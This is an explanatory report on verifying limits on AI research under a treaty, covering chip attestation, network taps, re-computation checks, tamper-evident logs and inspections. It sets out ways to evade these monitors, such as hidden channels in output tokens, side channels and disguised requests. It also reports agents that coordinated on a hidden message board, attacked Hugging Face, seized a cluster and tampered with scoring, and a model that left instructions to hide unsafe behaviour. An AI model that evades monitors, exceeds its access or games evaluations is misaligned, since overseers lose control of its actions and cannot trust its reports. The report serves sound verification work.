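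Combining reports from thousands of chips is still an open research problem. On the B300 servers tested in *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), Nvidia's confidential computing covers groups of up to eight GPUs, so a run on 25,000 chips would produce at least 3,125 separate sets of evidence. Computation could also enter a run disguised as ordinary training data, as Petrie and colleagues acknowledge. For example, research agents might write some of the data for a March run in January. The run's total would then include their work only if the January receipts stayed attached to the text.

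For customer inference, the report would give the hash of the released model, the hash of the software that serves it, and the number of tokens that the 40,000 chips produced, 10.4 trillion. The report for the research agents would have the same kinds of entries, with 2.6 trillion tokens on 10,000 chips. If the agents used an unreleased model, its hash would differ from the released model's. Inspectors would then notice if the laboratory moved 10,000 customer chips to those agents, even though the move would hardly change the power readings.

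But if the agents used the released model, the entries on the customer chips could stay the same. The programs that let an agent edit files and launch experiments can run on ordinary computers elsewhere. The AI chips only receive and return text, as they do for a customer's coding agent.

A stricter image could refuse any request that a registered customer had not signed. An attested report would then show that the software enforced this rule, but not who was using the customer's key or what they wanted. The laboratory's own staff might have customer accounts. Petrie and colleagues concede the general point, noting that a chip searching software for weaknesses does the same computation whether its user wants to repair or exploit them.

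Receipts might still provide some clues to the purpose. If the experiment chips also issued receipts, inspectors could compare the hashes of experiment code with those of text produced on customer chips. A match would be strong evidence that the "customer" was doing the laboratory's research, but inspectors could infer little from finding none, because any small edit to the code would prevent a match.

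Proving which model runs on the customer chips would still limit what undeclared agents could achieve. They could use only the model the company sells, and the rival state could buy access to it and test how good it is at research.

### Can rivals trust the same chip?

Petrie and colleagues see trusted hardware as a possible foundation for international AI governance. They argue that, ideally, a third party would inspect each state's laboratories and tell the others only whether that state had complied. Since the major powers are unlikely to agree on any organisation to do this, a device with a completely open design could do it instead.

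There is also a technical case for building verification into the chip. Baker and colleagues think built-in features could give the fullest view of what a chip computes, while outside instruments such as power meters leave room for error. Reliable signed records from every chip might reduce that error considerably.

Opponents think rival states will never trust the same complex chip. They propose that each state build its own monitoring devices, connect them to the same cables and compare the results. Both sides would then need to agree only on simple parts, such as the splitter that copies the signal.

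The best argument against relying on chips to attest to their own work is that nobody knows how to prove that a complex chip has no hidden backdoor. In 2013, researchers described a way to sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of a few transistors, which left its visible layout intact. Nuclear arms control has faced the same problem with much simpler electronics. In 2019, the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser proposed a warhead detector built around a 1970s processor with a few thousand transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100 AI chip. They chose such an old processor partly because nobody could have planned to sabotage it for that purpose so long ago.

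Inspectors would also have to trust the company that made the chip. A Chinese inspector who checked an H100's report would rely on Nvidia, an American company, for the fused key, the root certificate, the list of withdrawn certificates and the reference values. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip and cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence of one. American inspectors would face the same problem with chips from Huawei, which Baker and colleagues list among the companies that have built or announced confidential computing.

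Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips, scan them layer by layer and compare them with the published design. A chip can have up to 100 layers, but inspectors could save time by examining only the part that handles security. This could expose a factory that had altered some of the chips, but not a weakness hidden in the design, since every chip would match the design. Experts from both sides would have to study the design to find such a weakness.

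Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, features built into chips will have flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture. They put the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion. In 2024, research on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees received $4.1 million in grants.

Petrie and colleagues concede part of the opponents' case by moving verification off the AI chip and onto the guarantee processor, a smaller chip with a public design, and by accepting that early versions would need occasional physical inspections. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether two hostile governments could ever vet even that smaller chip to their satisfaction. The opponents' doubts seem justified for any treaty signed in the next few years, since nobody has yet shown that such a device can withstand tampering by a state that owns the building where it is installed.

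IFP recommends public hardware testbeds and prize competitions for verification technology, which could help test that claim. Until then, inspectors could use reports from existing chips as an easy first check and compare them with evidence from devices outside the host's control. If a chip attests that it ran the released model but a sample of its output could not have come from that model, the laboratory has either a faulty device or an undeclared model.

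## Checking declared inference with network taps and re-computation

Inspectors can obtain a sample of a chip's output without trusting the chip, because the output has to leave over a cable. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya proposes fingerprinting everything that passes along the cable and checking a random sample later. The sample would contain the model's input and output text. This would greatly help inspectors verify limits on research automation, because power readings and signed reports cannot show what an agent was working on. Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest breach to catch. If a treaty capped research agents, a laboratory would commit this breach by secretly running more of them than allowed, using its released model on the chips that serve its customers.

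### One request, from cable to verdict

Suppose the invented laboratory has moved some of its 40,000 customer chips to research agents without declaring it. One agent sends the model 20,000 tokens of training code and test results and asks for a change that would make training cheaper. The model replies with 600 tokens, and the laboratory records the exchange as customer work.

A network tap copies the traffic on a data-centre cable so that it can be fingerprinted. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a tap for use between rival states. It sits just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic, so it receives requests and replies as plaintext. Networks send data in packets, and the tap hashes the contents of one group of packets at a time, without identifying where a message begins or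 ends. The verifying state receives the hashes, while the inspected state keeps the plaintext and has to store it.

Either side might abuse this equipment. The verifying state's tap could leak secrets, so a glass splitter gives the inspected state a copy of everything the tap sends out. The inspected state computes the same hashes from its own records and confirms that nothing else has left. The laboratory could hide messages in unused parts of the packets or in their timing, so the device overwrites those parts and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Both states contribute to any random numbers the device needs, in a way that lets neither control the result. Both sides therefore need to trust only simple optical parts such as the splitter, not a complex chip.

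The laboratory also keeps a manifest, a list of what it says each stretch of traffic contained. Weeks later, the verifying state happens to pick the hashes that cover the agent's request and sends a challenge over a one-way link. The laboratory must produce the plaintext, the manifest entry and the technical details needed to rerun the request. If the plaintext is missing or does not match the hashes, the laboratory fails the challenge outright.

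The plaintext goes into a secure evaluation environment, a sealed computer inside the inspected facility that reads secret data and releases only an agreed answer. In Cankaya's design, it consists of at least three separate groups of machines, one trusted by each state and one by a third party. Each group checks the hashes, reassembles the messages, reruns the request on the declared model and screens the text for breaches. Running a large model takes fast AI chips that neither state fully trusts. A simpler, more secure computer therefore gives these chips the inputs but not the declared output, and compares the two outputs itself, so that a sabotaged chip cannot fake a match by copying the declared output.

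The three groups then compare verdicts. If they agree, the answer leaves over another split cable, and it may be just the hashes of the records that passed or failed. If they disagree, no answer leaves and an investigation begins.

In this example, the second run would match the first because the laboratory did use its released model. Only the screening program could expose the breach, by detecting that the "customer" was improving the laboratory's own training code.

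### Why the same request can give different answers

Re-computation means running a sample of declared work again to see whether it gives the declared output. This is difficult because, on real chips, a model often gives different outputs for the same input. Chips round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a chip kept only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 would give 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.8, and adding that to 100 would give 100.8, which rounds to 101. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the chip is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which one model was given the same question 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it was set to pick its most likely token every time.

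Companies also usually make the choice of tokens partly random. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score. A common method adds a random number, scaled by a setting called temperature, to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value from which any computer can reproduce the whole series. If the laboratory has to use known seeds, inspectors can reproduce the random numbers, and rounding is then the only innocent reason for their results to differ from the laboratory's.

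DiFR measures how far the declared text departs from what the declared model would have written with the same seed. The inspectors' computer reads the whole exchange at once, which is often three to five times as fast as generating it. For each token in the reply, it calculates

gap = highest total − total of the token that the laboratory declared.

The gap is zero when both computers choose the same token, as they did for more than 98% of tokens in honest runs. Rounding rarely changes the choice unless two tokens have almost equal totals, so most of the remaining gaps are small. A different model produces large gaps more often. Inspectors average the gaps over many tokens and raise an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold set from honest runs.

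### What DiFR detects

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models, all much smaller than the best models at frontier laboratories. They ran each model honestly on different chips and software, then introduced faults, such as storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 to save computation. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest model to check. The scores cover only thresholds that flag fewer than 1% of honest batches. A score of 1 means perfect detection, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

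| What the operator changed | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compressed the parameters to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compressed the model's working memory to 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Raised the temperature by a tenth | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The agent's 600-token reply would probably be enough to expose a heavily compressed model but not a subtler change. To detect a subtler change, inspectors would have to pool many replies, and an alarm would then apply to the whole batch instead of one exchange. The failure in the last row came from mixing different types of chip, which made results from an honest operator vary more. When the inspectors' chips and software matched the operator's, the method detected even the change in temperature within a few thousand tokens.

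The experiments did not test replacing the declared model with an entirely different one, which should be easier to detect than a compressed copy, or with a lightly retrained copy, which could be harder. The second omission matters more for a treaty because an unreleased research model might be a released one with some extra training.

Another version of DiFR compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. It detected the 4-bit compression almost perfectly from two tokens. But it shows only that the declared model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend using both versions where the stakes are high.

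### How many records to check

Inspectors could not re-run everything. At 100 tokens a second per chip and 600 tokens per reply, the 40,000 customer chips produce about 576 million replies a day. Fortunately, the number of checks depends on how small a breach inspectors want to find and hardly at all on the size of the data centre. If a share *p* of records breaches the rule and inspectors challenge *n* of them at random, then

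probability of finding at least one breach = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 0.1% of records are in breach, 3,000 challenges have a probability of 1 − 0.999^3,000, or about 95%, of finding at least one breach. This assumes that the screening program detects every breach in the records it checks. If it detects only half, the detectable share falls to 0.05%, and inspectors need about 6,000 challenges to reach the same 95%.

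A breach rate of 0.1% is very small for the invented laboratory, at about 40 of the customer chips. The table shows how many challenges give a 95% chance of finding at least one breach, assuming every chip produces the same number of records.

| Customer chips secretly running agents | Share of records in breach | Program recognises all breaches | Recognises half | Recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
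| 10,000 | 25% | 11 | 23 | 119 |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 119 | 239 | 1,200 |
| 40 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |

A few dozen random challenges would probably expose a move of 10,000 chips, which power readings could easily miss. About 120 challenges would be enough even with a poor screening program.

False alarms make small breaches much harder to prove. Suppose the program also flags 1% of compliant records. If 0.1% of records were in breach, it would flag about 60 compliant records and three in breach over 6,000 challenges. For at least half the alarms to be genuine, it could flag no more than about 0.05% of compliant records. The problem nearly disappears when the breach is large. If a quarter of the records came from research agents, 100 challenges would produce about 12 genuine alarms and one false one.

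The calculation also assumes that the program misses breaches at random. If the program always misses a certain kind of disguised request, a laboratory that learns this can disguise its breaches that way, and no number of challenges will find them.

### Judging what the work was for

The screening program has to decide whether a text is part of the laboratory's own research. Cankaya suggests using AI models as inspectors inside the sealed environment but does not settle how accurate they would be, so the 50% recognition rate above is only an illustration. Such a model would also have to resist text written to mislead it. *Agentic Witnessing*, a protocol that Cankaya cites, limits what an AI inspector can disclose by restricting its answers to true, false, unsure or error.

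Some requests should be easy to tell apart, such as one to repair a bank's payment software and one to improve a frontier model's training code. But the laboratory's customers may include universities and start-ups that train their own models, and their requests could look much like those of the laboratory's research agents. The treaty would have to specify whether the limit covers AI research by anyone or only by the laboratory.

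The sealed environment offers a way to separate the two. If the laboratory also had to submit its experiment code, a program could compare that code with what supposed customers had received. This could catch edited copies, which a comparison of hashes would miss. Inspectors could also ask for the other requests from the same account, since an agent that works for hours leaves a longer record than a single exchange.

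Inspectors can repeat these checks later with better tools, because the hashes keep the laboratory from rewriting old records. A disguise that works at first would also have to get past every screening program that the two states approve while the records are kept. The risk of later detection may deter a cautious government, but detection cannot undo what the agents have achieved by then. Later checks also require the laboratory to keep the plaintext for years and, for any re-computation, the old models and software.

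The inspected state would want a say in the choice of programs, because even a yes-or-no answer can reveal information. For example, a program that output "breach" whenever a text mentioned a particular training method would reveal to the rival whether the laboratory used that method. In Cankaya's design, the secure computers can check that both states have signed a program before running it.

### Who is to blame for a mismatch?

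An honest company can fail a re-computation check. Karvonen and colleagues report that a bug that stopped Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely tokens went undetected for weeks. They also tested five companies that sold access to the same open model. Three differed noticeably from the reference version, but two of those were using an older prompt format, which probably explained much of the difference. Under a treaty, a rival might have concluded from any of these cases that the company was running an undeclared model.

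Random noise also makes mismatches harder to interpret. If inspectors set the threshold to flag 1% of honest records, 3,000 challenges produce about 30 false alarms, though chance could easily make it 20 or 40. If an undeclared model produced 0.1% of the records, it would add about three more, too few to distinguish from chance. It would add about 75 if it produced 2.5% of them. The overall mismatch rate can therefore reveal a large breach, but inspectors need a test with far less noise to detect a small one.

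Cankaya proposes reproducing the original calculation exactly. The laboratory would record the type of chip, the model, the software, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests each chip was processing together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. He has written a program that imitates a chip's rounding for a model with 4 billion parameters, but has not yet optimised it for speed.

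Some differences can easily be traced to their cause even without exact records. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) checked the output of one type of Nvidia chip on another. Using a different compression format changed the results by more than 20 times the ordinary variation between the chips. Changing the number of requests processed together, or the number of chips sharing the work, had no effect distinguishable from this variation. Inspectors could therefore use a different type of chip from the laboratory's to check which format it ran, but not to check its records of how busy each chip was.

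Companies could also prevent the noise. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) did the calculations in whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order, and got identical results on ordinary processors and GPUs. It compared its speed only with its own slow version, so it is unclear how much the method would slow a commercial service. Cankaya and colleagues cite a more practical precedent: in April 2026, DeepSeek released software that makes a large commercial model reproducible, reportedly with little loss of speed.

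Exact replay would make mismatches rarer but would not show who caused the ones that remain. The checks won't deter cheating if a state can pass off every mismatch as a malfunction, and the agreement will soon collapse if its rival treats every malfunction as cheating. Cankaya wants the two states to test the system for typical faults beforehand and agree on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, until they can tell whether a mismatch was an error or intentional. He leaves the choice of steps to negotiators.

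Investigators could start with the pattern of mismatches. A faulty server should fail on all kinds of requests until someone repairs it, and a software bug should affect every server that runs the same version. Mismatches that cluster in one customer's records, across otherwise healthy servers, would be more suspicious. The verifying state's own machines could also be at fault. That state could even design them to fail on purpose, because each deliberate failure can send it one bit of information. The states would therefore need to agree on how many failures to tolerate before they investigate those machines.

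### Work that never crosses a tapped cable

A tap records only what passes through it. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device does not directly prevent hidden work inside a data centre, but is designed to stop the results from getting out unnoticed. This is a strong defence when the result is a trained model, which may fill a terabyte, but a weaker one for research, where the result may be a paragraph describing a better training method.

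The laboratory could still hide some data in the tapped traffic, because re-computation has to tolerate small differences between the declared text and the repeat. Cankaya and colleagues, drawing on *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), put this hidden capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. The invented laboratory's 50,000 inference chips produce 5 million tokens a second, so they could carry up to 500,000 hidden bits a second. Secretly sending out a one-terabyte model at that rate would take about six months, but the same capacity could carry more than 15,000 tokens of plain text a second, as much as 300 agents write. These figures assume the worst case, in which the laboratory controls every output and all its chips are busy. Exact re-computation would reduce the hidden capacity to nearly zero.

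If the taps were only at the edge of a building, an agent could write code, run it on experiment chips in the same building and read the results without any of it crossing a tapped cable. Cankaya therefore suggests dividing inference chips into groups of a few hundred and tapping every link between a group and the outside. An agent running elsewhere in the building would then have to send its requests through a tap. With 250 chips in each group, the laboratory's 50,000 inference chips would need 200 groups.

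A group of 250 chips could still support many agents and run small experiments for them. To detect this, inspectors would have to account for each group's computing time. At 100 tokens a second per chip, a group can produce 25,000 tokens a second. If its records show only 20,000 while the power meter shows every chip fully busy, a fifth of the work is missing from the records. This comparison is rough because speed varies with request length.

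Inspectors could also test whether a group is storing anything it should not, such as a hidden model, by filling its memory with random data and then requesting random pieces of it within a strict time limit. The group can respond in time only if it has kept the data, which leaves no room for anything else. Cankaya estimates that the test takes tens of minutes for the chips' fast memory and hours for the built-in drives. The group cannot serve customers during the test, so inspectors would run it only occasionally.

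Taps are harder to use on training and experiments than on inference. The chips in a training run exchange far more data than a chat service sends to its customers, and most of it is numbers that mean little without records of what the chips were processing. Inspectors would have to enclose the whole run or sample very fast internal cables. The engineering firm Amodo is testing whether simple glass splitters work at those speeds.

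Chips might also communicate by radio signals or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks shielding and jamming could hold such channels below a few thousand bits a second, which is much easier than eliminating them. At 1,000 bits a second, a channel carries about 30 tokens of plain text each second, less than one agent writes. Limits this low would rule out moving a model or supporting a large workforce of agents, but an occasional result could still be sent out.

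### Costs and pilots

Re-computation should take little computing power. To check 3,000 exchanges like the agent's, inspectors must process about 62 million tokens. If a chip reads 300 tokens a second, three times as fast as it writes them, all three groups of machines together need about seven chips for a day. Running the screening program and exactly imitating another chip's rounding both take more computing power.

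Storage costs more but is still manageable. Cankaya and colleagues note that chat services often send each token separately, with about 200 bytes of formatting. At that rate, replies from the 50,000 inference chips would take up about 86 terabytes a day, enough to fill about 1,600 hard drives of 20 terabytes each year. Prompts would add to this, especially because research agents send long files.

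Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration tap to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts costing less than salaries. Comparable equipment is already used outside AI. Deutsche Börse, for example, installed 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp traffic on its exchange. Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept the complete system only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These percentages are targets, since nobody has built the complete system.

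Security could cost more than any of the equipment. The sealed environment holds the laboratory's models and customer data next to machines that its rival controls, so even a leak of a few bits could matter. Both states would have to guard the environment constantly, though it may fill only three server racks.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs, might eventually make the sealed environment unnecessary. In one experiment that Cankaya cites, proving a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100. At that speed, 3,000 proofs would occupy 28 such chips for a day, and frontier models are much larger. A proof that the model ran correctly also does not show what the work was for. The laboratory would also have to prove the result of the screening program, which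 may itself be a large model.

Two pilots are testing parts of the system on real hardware. According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo is combining network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. The government-funded attackers at this site also control the test plan, which gives outsiders more reason to believe the results than if Lucid had designed its own tests.

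The announcement gives no detection rates for either pilot. The most useful results would be how often the attackers get work past the taps and how many false alarms an honest service raises under ordinary demand. Tests on a few racks cannot show what the system would cost in a full-size data centre. Cankaya's estimate for the taps assumes that total traffic is at most about a hundred times the traffic from customers' requests and replies, and he lists the actual makeup of the total traffic as an open question.

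## Keeping and inspecting logs of internal AI use

Inspectors would find it hard to tap the cables that carry data for training and experiments, but a laboratory keeps its own records of both to trace bugs, allocate chips and see who changed what. These records are also the best evidence of who chose an experiment, but outsiders see almost none of them. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) acknowledge a large gap in public information about how companies use their own models.

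### Who led the project?

Five kinds of record would be the most useful to an inspector.

| Record | Main fields | What they reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | Model, account, tokens, opening instruction, later messages from people | How closely a person directed the work |
| Experiment launches | Code version, chips, hours, who proposed and who launched it | Who designed the experiment |
| Code merges | Author, reviewer, time spent in review | Who wrote the change and whether anyone read it |
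| Human approvals | Name, time of request, time of answer, changes made | Whether approval was a real decision |
| Compute allocation | Project, chips requested and granted, who decided | Who sets priorities |

Suppose two teams at the invented laboratory each test 50 mixes of training data in April, with the same number of agents, chips and hours. On the first team, an agent assists a scientist. The scientist writes out all 50 mixes, and the agent codes and runs the tests. The scientist reads the results each evening, stops a dozen tests early and picks the winner. On the second team, an agent leads the project. A manager asks it to find a cheaper mix using up to 500 chips. The agent proposes the 50 mixes, drops the failures and picks the winner, and the manager approves its report four minutes after receiving it.

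Two projects could show the same totals of tokens, chip-hours and merged code but differ in their opening instruction, who wrote the list of experiments, how many messages people sent after the start, and who is recorded as making the final choice. A treaty that limits AI-led research needs logs with these fields, because the declared share of agent-led tasks depends on them.

Even a complete set of fields can mislead, because the scientist may have taken all 50 mixes from a chat with an agent the day before. Each proposal therefore needs a link to the session or document it came from, although an idea from a corridor conversation won't have one.

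### How a log can show tampering

A tamper-evident log is a record in which it is possible to detect whether someone has changed or deleted an entry. Suppose the invented laboratory logs a million entries a day, each with a serial number, a time and the hash of the previous entry. If someone later changes entry 5,000 to credit a person with designing an agent's experiment, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 5,001. Correcting that copy changes the hash of entry 5,001, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 5,002, and so on to the end of the log.

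The chain alone would not stop the laboratory from changing entries, because a computer can recalculate a million hashes in seconds, so the verifying state needs its own daily record. At the end of each day, software pairs up the million hashes and hashes each pair together, which leaves 500,000. It repeats this until, after about 20 rounds, a single hash remains, called the root. The laboratory signs the root and sends it to the verifying state. Changing any of the day's entries after that would produce a root that doesn't match the verifying state's copy. The next day's first entry includes the root, which links the two days' logs.

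Weeks later, the inspectors ask for entry 5,000. The laboratory hands over the entry and 20 other hashes. The inspectors hash the entry, then hash the result together with the first of the 20 hashes. They hash that result together with the second, and so on through the list. The final result should match the root they already hold. The 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, and a log of a billion entries would need 30 hashes. Public logs of website security certificates have used this method since 2013.

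The laboratory can also hash each field of an entry separately, together with a random number. It can then reveal when a manager approved an experiment without revealing the experiment's description, and the inspectors can still check the approval time against the root.

If the hashes match, the entry existed in exactly this form when the laboratory sent the root. The entry may still be false, and the log may be incomplete, since an unrecorded session leaves no gap in the serial numbers. The laboratory can also rewrite entries until it sends the root. Hourly roots would therefore be safer than daily ones, because the laboratory would have at most an hour to invent each false entry and make it agree with thousands of true ones.

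### Finding what the log leaves out

Nuclear inspectors find omissions by comparing an operator's books with their own measurements. A plant gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an itemised list of the type, quantity, form and location of its nuclear material, and the agency checks that the figures are consistent. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares 24 of the agency's tools with possible AI equivalents. She argues that the system works because the agency compares states' reports with inspectors' measurements and other sources. She suggests similar lists of data-centre hardware but rates their feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand them.

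Inspectors could treat computing work in the same way. The invented laboratory's 10,000 agent chips each produce 100 tokens a second, for a total of 86.4 billion a day. If a typical session lasts four hours at 50 tokens a second, the log should contain about 120,000 sessions a day. If the recorded sessions add up to only 77.8 billion tokens, the missing 8.6 billion equal a day's output from 1,000 chips, enough to run about 2,000 agents.

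The 20,000 experiment chips provide 14.4 million chip-hours in April, so the 3,000 recorded experiments should average 4,800 chip-hours each. If the recorded chip-hours fall 5% short of the total, about 150 experiments of average size are missing.

To check the log, the inspectors need a measurement from outside it, such as a reading from a power meter or a network tap, and their check can be no more precise than that measurement. If they can estimate the agents' output only to within 5%, the work of 500 chips, or about 1,000 agents, could be left out of the log without the inspectors noticing.

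Checking totals also fails if the laboratory records research under another heading, such as customer requests, because every chip-hour still appears in the log. Links between the records can help. If the laboratory had to record which session or person launched each experiment and which session wrote the code in each merge, an experiment launched by a "customer" would stand out. To hide 20,000 extra agents, the laboratory would have to credit their work to sessions already in the research log, and its 20,000 recorded agents would then appear to write as much code as 40,000.

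### When agents write the records

A log can be false even if the laboratory is honest, because agents write some of the entries and may be able to alter others. The most serious warning so far was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test of their hacking skills. IFP reports that the agents also took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

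METR concluded that the attack's main purpose was probably to find out how the test's scoring system worked. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that the agents also tried to interfere with that system. The reported target was a score rather than a log, but a score is also a record that companies rely on to judge what their models can do.

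OpenAI was also slow to identify its own agents as the likely attackers. It did so on 20 July, after the attack had ended on 13 July and Hugging Face had disclosed it on 16 July. California sued the company in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", a claim no court has yet tested.

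In another case, OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions for later versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An agent that writes such instructions could also write a misleading summary of an experiment.

The best protection is to prevent agents from changing the most important parts of the log. The software that assigns chips and runs the models can record the time, account, model, tokens and chips for each job, and agents don't need write access to these fields. The July agents took over a whole cluster, so this software should run on separate machines. Hourly roots also help, because an agent that broke in at three o'clock could not secretly change what the log recorded at one. For approvals, the laboratory could require a person to touch a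 physical security key, so that an agent with access to a manager's account could not approve its own experiments.

Agents would still write the summaries, reasons and conclusions. Inspectors can compare a sample of these with the full transcripts, but a small sample will often miss rare falsehoods. If one session in 1,000 had a misleading summary, the laboratory would produce about 120 misleading summaries a day, but a random sample of 400 sessions would miss them all about two thirds of the time. The laboratory would need to check far more sessions itself.

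A rival that found one of those 120 summaries could not easily tell whether the agent or the state had falsified it, so a government could blame any discrepancy on its agents. A treaty could avoid this problem by making the inspected state responsible for its totals, whoever wrote the entries, and by requiring it to report any false entries it finds.

### An inspection, step by step

Suppose the laboratory has declared that agents led 30% of its research tasks in April. The two states have already agreed on a short list of questions, such as "Did a named person choose this experiment before it started?", with worked examples for difficult cases. Neither state can add a question without the other's consent.

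Once the laboratory has sent all of April's roots, the states jointly draw 400 tasks at random. The laboratory loads the records of those tasks into the sealed computer on its premises, along with the hashes that tie each record to a root. If a record is missing or does not match, the inspectors can demand an explanation.

AI inspectors, models approved by both states, then read the full records and answer each question only with yes, no or unsure. People from both sides watch the machines and seals but never see the text. Releasing 400 separate yes-or-no answers reveals up to 400 bits of information, while releasing only the number of yes answers reveals fewer than nine bits.

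AI inspectors will make mistakes, but both states can allow for them if they know how often these happen. Suppose the models recognise 90% of AI-led tasks and wrongly label 10% of the others as AI-led. Then

reported share = 0.9 × true share + 0.1 × (1 − true share).

If the declared 30% is correct, the models' result should be about 34%. If the true share is 60%, it should be about 58%. With 400 tasks, either result would be within about five percentage points of these values in 95% of samples, so the inspectors could easily distinguish 30% from 60%, but not from 33%. The states would have to measure the models' error rates on records labelled by experts from both sides.

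Managed access sets the rules for whatever inspectors cannot settle with the sealed computer. The laboratory might let human inspectors read some log fields, let only the AI inspectors read others, and withhold a few entirely. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host that refuses full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern another way. For example, a laboratory that withheld an experiment's description could let the inspectors question the person who approved the experiment.

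### Thirty inspectors at a factory gate

The American inspections at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk show how much a rival can check without going inside. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty inspectors lived beside the factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left, to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20 missile. The factory still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage was very similar. The inspectors could measure vehicles big enough to hold a missile, X-ray part of the load and have up to eight missile canisters opened each year, but they had no right to tour the assembly halls.

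An AI laboratory's experiments and training runs pass through its job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to them. Inspectors could receive a list of every job with its time, number of chips and declared purpose, and choose a few to examine in detail. The hypothetical laboratory starts about 100 experiments a day, so even a small team could keep up with the list.

A missile could leave Votkinsk only through the gate, where inspectors could recognize it by its size. The scheduler is a weaker checkpoint because agents can do much of their research between experiments, by reading results and writing code. Inspectors would also have to judge what the work was for. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. They add that the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, but AI changes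 so quickly that inspectors would have to keep revising the rules for it.

They also expect recruitment to be difficult. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at frontier AI companies. Paying thirty inspectors $1 million each would cost $30 million a year, which is small compared with the price of a large data centre. But people with the right skills would often come from the companies they inspect, or hope to work there later.

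Under a treaty between Washington and Beijing, the two countries would probably inspect each other, as at Votkinsk. In the 33 treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, the parties inspected each other in 95% of bilateral cases. Multilateral agreements used an international body about ten times as often as bilateral ones.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Some American companies have now given outsiders extensive inside access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, independent experts with lasting access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) points out that he conceded Anthropic is still "choosing what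 to include and omit" in its own reports. Embedded evaluators could check a company's claims "at the level of nuts and bolts", a phrase quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to admit embedded evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors, and whether anyone would detect it (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The table compares the two arrangements, using details from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and statements by the companies and evaluators.

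| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Agreed models, questions and periods |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Substantive talks only with approved staff, unless OpenAI is told |
| Withheld | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Material that OpenAI withholds for security, technical or commercial reasons |
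| Publication | No veto over findings; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI's other three pilots are also limited in scope. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of model behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

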